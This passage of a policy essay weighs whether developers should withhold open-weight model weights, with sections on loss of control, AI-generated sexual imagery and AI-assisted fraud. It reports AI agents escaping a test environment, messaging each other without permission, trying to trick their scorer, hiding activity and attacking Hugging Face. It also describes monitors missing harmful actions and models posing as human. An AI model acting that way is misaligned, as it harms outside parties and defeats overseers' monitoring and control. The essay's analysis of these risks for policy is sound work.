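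Huang and colleagues then ran each model through 400 simulated cases in which it could pursue a harmful goal while another AI model reviewed the record of its actions. A run counted as a failure if the model reached the goal and the reviewer missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the failure rate was 0.84, though with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation was 0.57 when they compared individual models on individual scenarios, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting a particular failure.

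Ability alone did not explain the results, since GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having similar abilities. A rule based only on computing power or general ability would therefore treat a better-behaved model like a worse one. The researchers also lowered failure rates with targeted fine-tuning and monitoring, which anyone running open weights could adopt or ignore. Like other tests, theirs could make a model look safer than it is if the model behaved well only when it recognised a simulation.

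### The case that the risks are underestimated

The February 2026 blog post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that forecasts of AI danger wrongly ignore open models. Even if companies such as Anthropic learn to control their own systems, their methods do nothing to control open models that thousands of other people run with few precautions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies to this argument that, by the time open models become dangerous, he expects governments and companies to have much stronger closed systems that can detect and stop the threat. The post counters that this would require worldwide surveillance of people who run open models, which no country could introduce alone or quickly. It also argues that closed models' lead, 6 to 12 months at the time, is too small. This is a serious problem for plans that rely on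 the most advanced companies to protect everyone else, but it does not show that any existing open model would resist control. The post does not support regulating open models today, and proposes using the time before the risks become extreme to look for alternatives.

Some developers already treat loss of control as grounds for stopping a release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists it as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026, by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI, advises developers to suspend or postpone the release of any model that crosses a "red line" for loss of control, meaning an outcome they consider unacceptable. The red lines come from a broader framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

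These red lines are compatible with the framework's decision not to count loss of control among the risks that open weights make worse. A model that escaped control would be unacceptable whether open or closed, so a developer should not publish one, even if publishing weights has not so far made escape more likely.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The two models OpenAI named, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, were closed-weight.

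The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Outside investigators from Redwood and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were mainly trying to learn how its automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They also hid some of their activity. The three investigators, including Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

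The agents' behaviour fits the definition of misalignment, because OpenAI had not intended them to attack anyone. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the idea of a rogue AI, noting that people at OpenAI had chosen to switch off some safeguards, according to WTOP's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). His point is a good argument for holding the company responsible, but it offers little reassurance about open-weight models, since their users can switch off safeguards too.

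A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented the attack, which came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. Better containment and monitoring might have prevented it, although Axios reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

OpenAI's control over its own models also helped less than it might have. The company did not learn that its agents were responsible until July 20, about a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes earlier evidence that the agents had taken over two user accounts by May 13, and reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other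 incidents only after outsiders made them public.

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could act in ways that the developer of an open-weight model could not. By late July it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). If the weights had been public, other people could have kept running the model, and Hugging Face would have had no single company to hold responsible. A Cornell professor employed by Google DeepMind points out this second advantage of closed models in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026).

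Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that the attack strengthened the case for open models because defenders need near-frontier tools "within hours or even minutes", as quoted by WTOP. His company sells services around open models, but its own use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack is evidence for his argument. The incident therefore supports withholding a model that has already behaved this way, but it also shows why defenders need good open models.

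### Greenblatt's levels in late 2026

By late 2026 both open and closed models could copy themselves in tests on easy targets, but nobody appears to have documented one surviving on its own outside a test. In the July attack, which involved closed models, OpenAI's agents were apparently active on the internet for several days before anyone stopped them, and they got into accounts on four outside services. Forlini's two accounts do not describe the agents copying their own weights to new machines, so the attack falls short of the replication and adaptation that Greenblatt had in mind. The replication tests left out defenders, who might stop a model in practice, but the attack makes that less reassuring because the real defenders took days to respond.

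It is harder to tell whether any model had reached the level for AI research, because the share of work that AI does is not the same as the speed of progress. Suppose AI does a share p of the research, k times as fast as people would, while people do the rest at their usual speed:

research speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

If AI did a third of the work five times as fast, research would go 1.36 times as fast. For research to go 1.5 times as fast, AI would have to do about 42% of the work at that pace. AI does not speed up experiments that have to wait for computing power, and Greenblatt notes that much depends on how far computing power limits progress. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI does a large share of its research and still be below his level.

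Outsiders have few ways to check how far a developer has automated AI research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists measures of this automation among the things researchers still need to develop, along with ways for authorities to learn when a company uses a powerful system internally. A developer might pass 1.5 without anyone outside being able to confirm it, and some may exaggerate their progress to attract investors.

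If a closed model reached the research level by late 2026, a lag of three to nine months would put an open-weight equivalent in 2027. The new model would also shorten later lags by speeding up research. If research ran 1.5 times as fast, a nine-month lag would shrink to six months, and society would have less time to adapt before each new ability became available in downloadable weights.

### The premises for loss of control

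July's attack is good evidence for the first two premises as they apply to serious misbehaviour. Capable models can do damage nobody asked for, and sometimes do. Full loss of control also requires that people be unable to stop the system. OpenAI was slow to notice its agents, but it could still shut the prototype down.

The case for restricting models below Greenblatt's levels is weakest on marginal risk. People who run open-weight models may not monitor them, but OpenAI's own monitoring failed for a week. Open weights also help safety research, and that help could outweigh any added danger. The third premise is much more plausible for models above his levels, since published weights would let careless developers do AI research faster or mean that escaped copies could always be replaced.

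A restriction might work better against a model used to speed up research than against a small one that spreads by itself, because few developers can train a model near the frontier and using one for research takes a lot of computing power. But American or European rules alone would not bind the Chinese developers who lead in open weights. Z.AI helped write the red lines, which is a modest sign that a Chinese developer might withhold such a model, although the framework is voluntary.

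The main drawback of a restriction would be the loss of outside safety research that depends on access to model weights. Companies could reduce that loss by letting vetted researchers fine-tune and inspect closed models, which would also weaken Greenblatt's main argument for publishing weights.

Loss of control therefore does not justify withholding the weights of a model that falls below both of Greenblatt's levels. A developer that has reason to think a model is near either level should keep the weights private until outside testers have studied the model with its safeguards removed and measured how much it speeds up research. If the testers confirm a speed-up of about 1.5 times, the developer should keep withholding the weights until there are reliable ways to detect and correct misalignment.

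## Nonconsensual sexual imagery

Loss of control is mostly a fear about future models, but people already use open-weight models to make sexual images of others without their consent. Nonconsensual intimate imagery is any nude or sexual picture or video of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's agreement. It includes real photographs, such as those leaked by a former partner, and deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of real people.

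The Internet Watch Foundation is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) defines AI-generated child sexual abuse material as imagery, made wholly or partly with AI, of the sexual abuse of children. The definition does not depend on consent because children cannot consent. The child shown may be real or invented, but offenders often train models on recordings of real abuse, so even an image of an invented child can involve real victims.

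### How open models produce it

An image model draws a picture from a written description. General image models cannot reliably draw people who rarely appeared in their training data, so users of open models combine them with add-ons. An add-on is a small file, trained on pictures of one person, that makes the model reproduce that person's appearance without changing its weights. People can make add-ons on ordinary home computers, copy them easily and use them offline. The foundation reports that some newer models can imitate a person without an add-on.

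Other people use "nudify" websites and apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The operator runs the model, so customers need no technical skill.

### Counts of models and images

The best measure of add-ons comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of the public records of every model that uploaders to one popular hosting site had tagged as depicting a celebrity. The study found 34,439 models, 80% of them add-ons, with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also labelled by hand about 2,080 models of real people from this site and a larger, general-purpose one, and 96% depicted women.

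This research does not show how many sexual images people made. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run the models. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude", but the site banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. One person can download many files, so there are fewer users than downloads. But the count leaves out privately shared files, and each file can produce any number of images.

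In 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Girls appeared in 97% of the images in which analysts recorded the child's sex. In the first half of 2026, analysts assessed 6,310 still images as such, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

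These figures are a poor guide to how much material offenders make. The foundation expects that much of it is on private devices and encrypted networks that it cannot monitor. A 14% rise to 8,029 implies a total of about 7,040 in 2024, nearly all of it still images. If the foundation counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third in 2025, to 4,586, before rising sharply in 2026. These swings may partly reflect which websites the analysts examined. The increase in videos is harder to explain this way, and it fits the arrival of better video models.

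### Surveys of victims

Surveys suggest that many teenagers have encountered sexual deepfakes. In a 2026 survey that the foundation cites, 12% of British 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake, though not necessarily one of themselves. The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) quotes a UNICEF estimate that people made sexual deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 2025.

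Children are also reporting more suspected fake sexual images of themselves. Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

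There is less survey evidence about the effects on victims. In a 2017 Canadian survey of people whose childhood abuse was recorded, nearly 70% constantly feared being recognised from the images, and 30% said they had been. The survey predates modern AI and concerned real abuse, but synthetic images can also cause lasting distress. One girl, whose classmates made a fake nude of her when she was 14, told a newspaper that the shame and guilt were the same as with a real photograph.

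The first two premises therefore hold. Models can make these images, and many people want to use them for that purpose.

### How much depends on open weights

The third premise, that published weights add to the harm, is strongest for child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate it. Its analysts found that offenders on some forums warned each other against cloud services, because a company could identify them. Casper and colleagues reached the same conclusion. The foundation has not measured what share of the material comes from open models, but offenders' fear of being traced is a good reason to think many would not move to a closed service.

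Closed services can also do great harm with images of adults. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real people. According to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, or more than 270,000 a day. "Sexualised" is a broader term than "nude", and the estimate may include pictures of people who do not exist, so the number of nonconsensual intimate images is smaller by an unknown amount.

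Grok's users made nonconsensual sexual images without downloading the model's weights. X announced restrictions in January, after the images had spread, so a company's control over a model helps victims only if the company uses it in time.

Nudify services are harder to classify. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that 181 such sites averaged more than 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to 444. These figures do not show which models the sites used, but their operators have a reason to prefer open-weight models, because no developer can cut off their access. Withholding weights might therefore have made some of these services harder to build, but authorities can also act against the services directly.

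Many of the people who make these images would probably not run a model at home. In Spain, investigators of a 2023 case identified 11 boys who had made or shared fake nudes of 20 girls, generated with an app. After a much larger wave of deepfakes in South Korea in 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Shutting down easy-to-use services could prevent many such cases even if open models remain available, though it would do less to stop determined offenders, who already have the weights.

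### Computing thresholds miss image models

The restrictions that target frontier models do little against this harm. Image models small enough to run on a home computer probably fall far below the computing thresholds of California (10^26 operations) and the European Union (10^25), and add-ons certainly do. Suppose that someone trains an add-on for a whole day on a graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second, a generous figure for a home computer:

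10^14 × 86,400 = 8.6 × 10^18 operations

California's threshold is more than 11 million times higher, and Europe's is more than a million times higher. China's proposed condition of 2 trillion parameters would not cover such models either.

Lowering the threshold would not help much. A limit low enough to include add-ons would also cover a vast number of harmless models, such as those that draw cartoons or sort medical scans, because computing power is a very poor guide to whether a model can imitate a person. A rule would have to define image models by what they can produce.

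Even a well-aimed rule would come too late for models already in circulation, as Kapoor and colleagues recognised in 2024. The fourth premise therefore fails for existing models, though it could still hold for future ones.

### Laws against sharing

The main American law, the Take It Down Act, deals with images after someone has made them. It became law on May 19, 2025, and makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 19, 2026, websites that carry users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites on May 20, according to Newsroom America. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can complain when a site misses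 the deadline.

The FTC's warning letters and complaints page show that it is enforcing the law, but not how many images have been removed or whether fewer people are making them. The Act applies equally to images from open models, closed models and cameras, which is an advantage over rules about weights. But the victim first has to know that the image exists, and The Legal 500 notes that finding out can be difficult. The law also does nothing about images that people make and keep to themselves.

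### Laws against tools

The European Union goes further. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned the sale, launch and use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible, argued that removing images after the harm is done is far from enough, as quoted in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

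The law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted by 444, thinks the ban can also apply to a general image generator that lacks adequate protection, if users can predictably get such images from it "without substantial technical modification" (in translation). It is unclear whether an open-weight model that needs an add-on to imitate a particular woman would count as substantially modified. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until January 8, 2027. If they treat add-ons as a predictable use, developers could have to choose between building protections that users can remove and keeping new image models out of the European market.

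The ban is only days old, so nobody can yet have measured its effect. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects it to make such images harder to produce and to push large companies towards better protections, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The ban will be harder to enforce against services outside Europe. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports a warning that many national authorities may lack the legal powers to enforce it.

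Britain has made it a crime to adapt an AI model so that it produces child sexual abuse material, or to distribute such a model. Developing one carries up to five years in prison, according to The Free Press Journal. The law fits the problem better than a rule about frontier models would, because it covers even add-ons made with little computing power, without restricting ordinary image models. Offenses are hard to detect, however, because an offender can keep and use the file offline.

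American states may find it harder to ban tools. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block it. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt, condemns nudification apps but argues that the law is far too broad and violates the constitutional right to free speech. A narrower law might survive such a challenge.

### Removal by hosting sites

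Hawkins and colleagues' study of hosting sites gives the clearest sign that a targeted measure can work. The site with the 34,439 celebrity models banned sexual pictures of real people but, as of December 2024, did not clearly ban models that could make them, so uploaders could publish one as long as its sample pictures were not sexual. The site also banned photorealistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no model there designed to break that rule. The site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material.

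The larger general site prohibited content that depicts people without their consent. About 4% of the models the researchers examined there were of real people, compared with 18% on the other site. The rules may explain part of this difference, but the two sites also attract different users.

Removal from public sites could also slow the supply of add-ons, because some uploaders are very active. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded all the celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Determined offenders would still have other sources. In December 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 models on a single dark web forum. Stricter hosting rules therefore mainly make abuse less convenient for casual users.

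### What withholding an image model would have achieved

Some supporters of open models accept that releasing image models has already gone too far. In April 2026 Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that image generation was "well past the first red line", which he defined as enabling nonconsensual deepfakes with readily available open-weight models.

The first widely used open image models came out in 2022. Withholding them would not have prevented deepfakes, which had become popular around 2017, and another developer would probably have published a similar model before long. The delay would still have spared some victims. It would have helped more if governments and hosting sites had used it to prepare, but they moved too slowly for a few months to make much difference. The US requirement that platforms remove nonconsensual sexual images took effect in 2026, almost four years after those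 models were released.

A later release gives a better estimate. Hawkins and colleagues compared an older family of open image models with a new one published in August 2024. By about the end of that year, models of real people based on the new family had 721,705 downloads on the main site in their sample, against 759,049 for the older family:

721,705 / (721,705 + 759,049) = 49%

Withholding the new family would have prevented at most about half of these downloads. The true figure is lower, because some users would have chosen the older models instead. If half of the new family's users had done so, an invented share, the figure would be about 24%. Uploads of celebrity models to the site also jumped in the month of the release. The researchers attribute the broader growth mainly to cheaper ways of training add-ons, which would have improved the older models too.

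A developer in August 2024 could have foreseen much of this harm, since thousands of AI models made to depict real women were already public. On that evidence, publishing a better model without an effective safeguard against such use was wrong, even though withholding it would have prevented only part of the harm. Developers now face the same decision with video. The rise from 13 to 3,443 abuse videos in one year suggests that a new capability can add a great deal of harm even when older image models remain available.

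Developers should therefore keep the weights of a new image or video model private if the model makes realistic sexual imagery of real people or children much easier to produce than existing open models do. Testing for this is legally difficult because generating child abuse material is a crime even for testers, though Britain has moved to let authorised bodies such as the foundation carry out these tests. Once a model is public, laws against nudify services and purpose-built add-ons, together with stricter hosting rules, can prevent more harm than any restriction on weights.

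## Fraud and voice cloning

Open models can imitate a person's voice as well as their appearance, and criminals use such imitations to steal money. Voice cloning uses a recording of someone to generate new speech in their voice. But most fraud needs only a believable message, so language models matter at least as much as voice models.

### Where AI enters a scam

In most online scams, criminals choose targets, write to them, keep up a conversation until the targets trust them, sometimes imitate a voice or face, and collect the money. A language model makes the first three steps cheaper because it can gather public information about targets, write and translate messages, and reply at any hour. Voice-cloning and face-swapping models make imitation cheaper. None of these models provides an account to receive the money or a way to launder it.

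The clearest account of how scammers divide their work comes from research on romance-baiting, in which they befriend or court someone for weeks and then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people from inside these operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust, mostly by text and from scripts. Senior staff then took over to get the money. Insiders consistently said that last step was too important to leave to a machine.

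AI can therefore take over most of the labour in such a scam without taking over the step that brings in the money.

### What the loss figures can show

The newest official loss figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims in the United States and elsewhere. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives total losses of $20.9 billion for 2025, 26% more than the year before. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of this. The table shows the five types of online fraud with the largest losses. In business email compromise, criminals typically pose as an executive or business partner to get a company to send them money.

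| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
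| All complaints, including other crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

These shares probably understate how often criminals use AI, because a victim who did not notice it would not mention it. The FBI draws this conclusion from the gap between the two investment figures. But the figures overstate what AI caused, since many of the same scams would have worked without it. They do not separate open models from closed services, so they cannot show how much fraud depends on published weights.

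Losses from cloned voices look small by comparison. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes using a cloned voice.

### Tests of phishing and long conversations

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four kinds of email on a total of 101 people. The click rate was 12% for arbitrary phishing emails and 54% both for emails written by human experts and for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself. Human help raised the AI's rate to 56%, but the groups were too small for that difference to be meaningful. Since AI only matched the experts, its advantage was cost. The study estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable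 when attackers target large audiences.

AI had less of an edge in a small test of short messages. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) reported that 25 people said they would click on 28% of the text messages GPT-4 wrote for them and 21% of those students wrote, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither study measured how much money people lost, and many people who click a link never pay anyone.

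Gressel and colleagues tested a longer deception, in which 22 volunteers exchanged messages for seven days with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI system that mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was instructed to deny being an AI. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten volunteers (46%) and the human about four (18%). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

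This experiment shows that an AI system can keep a person's trust for a week, but it is weaker evidence that AI beats professional scammers. The two partners recommended different apps, the employees lacked scammers' experience, and the study required volunteers to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. It is also much easier to persuade someone to install a free app than to send their savings.

### Whether people recognise a cloned voice

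Listeners often mistake a clone for the real person when they do not know the speaker well. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 voices with the commercial service ElevenLabs. When 304 people judged whether two clips came from the same speaker, the typical listener said yes for 83% of pairs of a real voice and its clone, compared with 100% of pairs from one real person and 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices. Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

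Listeners did worse with scam scripts. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half in AI voices and half in human ones. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the below-chance score may be due to those particular recordings. The AI voices also did not imitate anyone in particular.

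Relatives may be harder to fool. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested only strangers' voices, and notes that people remember the voices of partners and friends in detail. But a parent who thinks a child is in danger may not listen critically, and researchers could not ethically test that with a realistic call. Training people to detect fakes does not look promising. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not help them tell AI voices from human ones.

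### Scammers' use of closed language models

The scammers whose tools are known have mostly used closed services. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI. All said they used ChatGPT at work, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. They pasted text in and out by hand. Some operations were testing ways for one worker to run several conversations at once.

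OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 31, 2026) describes a network, very likely operating from Cambodia, that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as police officers demanding fines. Its members used ChatGPT to create false identities and translate conversations on WhatsApp and Telegram. They also made fake trading screens and images of forged passports. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and banned the accounts. It estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of people, but could not verify the losses they mentioned.

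This case shows that the developer of a closed model can find and remove scammers, though here only after another company had noticed them. A ban is also less effective when scammers can use other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that the groups the company banned increasingly appeared to use several models.

Safeguards on closed models are weakest against scams that look like friendship. When Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as human, none disclosed that it was an AI when asked. The researchers then ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three moderation tools that developers can add to their products, and none of the tools correctly identified any of them. One of the tools, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands for payment. A romance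 scammer can keep such content out of the model's conversations by having a human take over to ask for money.

Some services fail to block even open requests for help with fraud. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that Meta AI wrote a phishing email without refusing or giving a warning, although the request stated its malicious purpose.

### Open and closed voice tools

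Closed voice services have been careless too. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). These four, including ElevenLabs, only asked users to declare, for example by ticking a box, that they had the right to clone the voice (IT Brew, *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse*, 2025). A fifth required a recorded consent statement, which the testers said was easy to get around.

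The best-known misuse of a cloned voice also involved a closed service. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, which charged as little as $5 a month. The call was meant to influence an election, but a scammer could have bought the same service.

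Copies of Microsoft's open speech model VibeVoice remained available after the company tried to withdraw it. Microsoft released VibeVoice in late August 2025 and removed its code within two weeks, after finding uses "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). It did not say what those uses were, so the case is not evidence that criminals used the model for fraud. Users backed up the project on September 4, after Microsoft had taken down the original code and models, according to the log of an unofficial copy, also called *VibeVoice* (2025). The larger model's weights had then been public for only nine days. People could still download a copy from Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf* page in August 2026.

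Withdrawing VibeVoice therefore did not keep it from anyone who wanted it. It is uncertain how much harm its continued availability added, because a scammer could get a good clone from a paid service after ticking a consent box. Open voice models will matter more if those services start to check consent properly.

### Whether withholding weights would reduce fraud

The premises about ability and intent plainly hold, but the case for withholding frontier weights fails on marginal risk and effectiveness. Scams succeed with weak models and with no model at all. The AI that won volunteers' trust in a 2025 experiment ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Open-weight models that match GPT-5, which is newer than both, are already public, so scammers would have a more capable model than those in the experiment even if the next frontier model were kept private.

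Better conversation also runs into other limits. A scam needs victims, skilled staff to get the money, and accounts to receive it:

completed scams per week = the smallest of (victims ready to pay, victims senior staff can handle, payments the accounts can receive)

In a hypothetical example, a group holds 2,000 conversations a week, and 1% of them, or 20, lead to a victim who is ready to pay. Its senior staff can handle 30 victims a week and its accounts can receive 24 payments, so it completes all 20 scams. If a model raises the number of conversations tenfold, to 20,000, there are 200 victims ready to pay, but the group completes only 24 scams, a fifth more than before, because its accounts can't receive more payments.

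The best reply is that a group running a capable model on private machines could hold thousands of conversations at once, and no AI company could ban its accounts. The FBI already warns that AI lets investment scammers generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. A group with more victims than it can handle can also choose the richest. If the average loss in the example rose from $20,000 to $40,000, weekly losses would rise from $400,000 to $960,000 with only four more scams a week.

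Open weights would remove two obstacles that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models because they feared government surveillance, but a downloaded model can run without sending data to its developer. Insiders also said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI services. That comparison dates from 2025 at the latest, and cheap open-weight models may have changed it since. Automation would make scam groups harder to raid because they would need fewer workers in one place.

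This reply is a strong argument against publishing the first model that can run such conversations, but it does little to justify adopting a rule now, because existing open-weight models can probably run them already. Future models might add to the harm if they could take over the final step of persuading victims to pay and do it as well as experienced scammers. RUSI suggests preparing for criminals' move to open-weight models by clarifying how British investigators may use their existing powers in such cases.

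### Controls on payments, calls and accounts

Payment controls would probably help the most, because they apply whichever model the criminals used and also stop scams that involve no AI. In the invented example, halving the number of payments the group can receive would cut weekly losses from $960,000 to $480,000. Real controls have to cover more than banks, because complaints involving cryptocurrency made up $659 million of the $893 million in losses linked to AI, about 74%. Victims also lost $389 million through machines that turn cash into cryptocurrency, 58% more than in 2024. Limits on these machines and delays on large first-time transfers would affect some honest customers, but they would harm far fewer people than a ban on open models.

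Intervening before a victim pays can also work. The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. Victims still reported $7.2 billion in such losses in 2025.

Banks should not rely on a customer's voice to confirm who is calling. In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, the error rate of one automatic speaker-recognition system rose from 6% with genuine recordings to 20% with clones. The system was built for forensic work, so banks' systems may do better or worse.

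Telephone companies can block suspicious calls, and the authorities can punish those that do not. Lingo Telecom, which carried the false Biden calls, received a $1 million fine. These measures help against cloned voices on ordinary phone lines but not against scams that take place entirely in messaging apps.

Messaging and dating platforms can see suspicious behaviour, such as one account writing to hundreds of strangers, even when the scammer uses a private model. WhatsApp's lead to OpenAI came from the platform side of the scam. Platforms can also make each false account more expensive through stricter identity checks, whichever model writes the messages. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a profile. Closed language models can help with detection too. In the 2024 phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the purpose of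 well over 90% of emails. Detecting romance scams would require tools that examine weeks of conversation, because each message may look innocent. Such monitoring would reduce users' privacy, and a platform that encrypts messages could not do it on its own servers.

Fraud therefore does not justify withholding the weights of frontier language models. The case for withholding voice-cloning models is somewhat stronger, but only once the main closed services check that speakers have consented to having their voices cloned. Until then, a criminal can pay for one of those services instead. This judgement could change if evidence from raided scam operations showed that groups using private copies of the newest models stole much more from each victim than groups using older ones.

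## Many small harms and single catastrophes

Fraud and fake sexual imagery cause diffuse harm. Most incidents hurt only one person or family, but the total may be huge. Catastrophic harm comes from a single event large enough to reach a harm threshold, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity. The small-uplift assumption removes the clearest example of a catastrophe, a biological attack, so the case for withholding weights then depends heavily on whether diffuse harm should count.

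### How rules add up damage

Most frontier AI rules that measure harm assess each incident separately. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, for example, set their threshold at harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Britain's National Protective Security Authority uses a similar scale, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). It defines severe harm as 101 to 1,000 deaths or billions of pounds of economic damage from one incident. European law sets no such number, but *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that European reporting rules also assess incidents individually.

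Companies' safety policies mostly concern what a model can do, and Zhang notes that nearly all of them set triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Public databases of AI incidents cover a much wider range of harms. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

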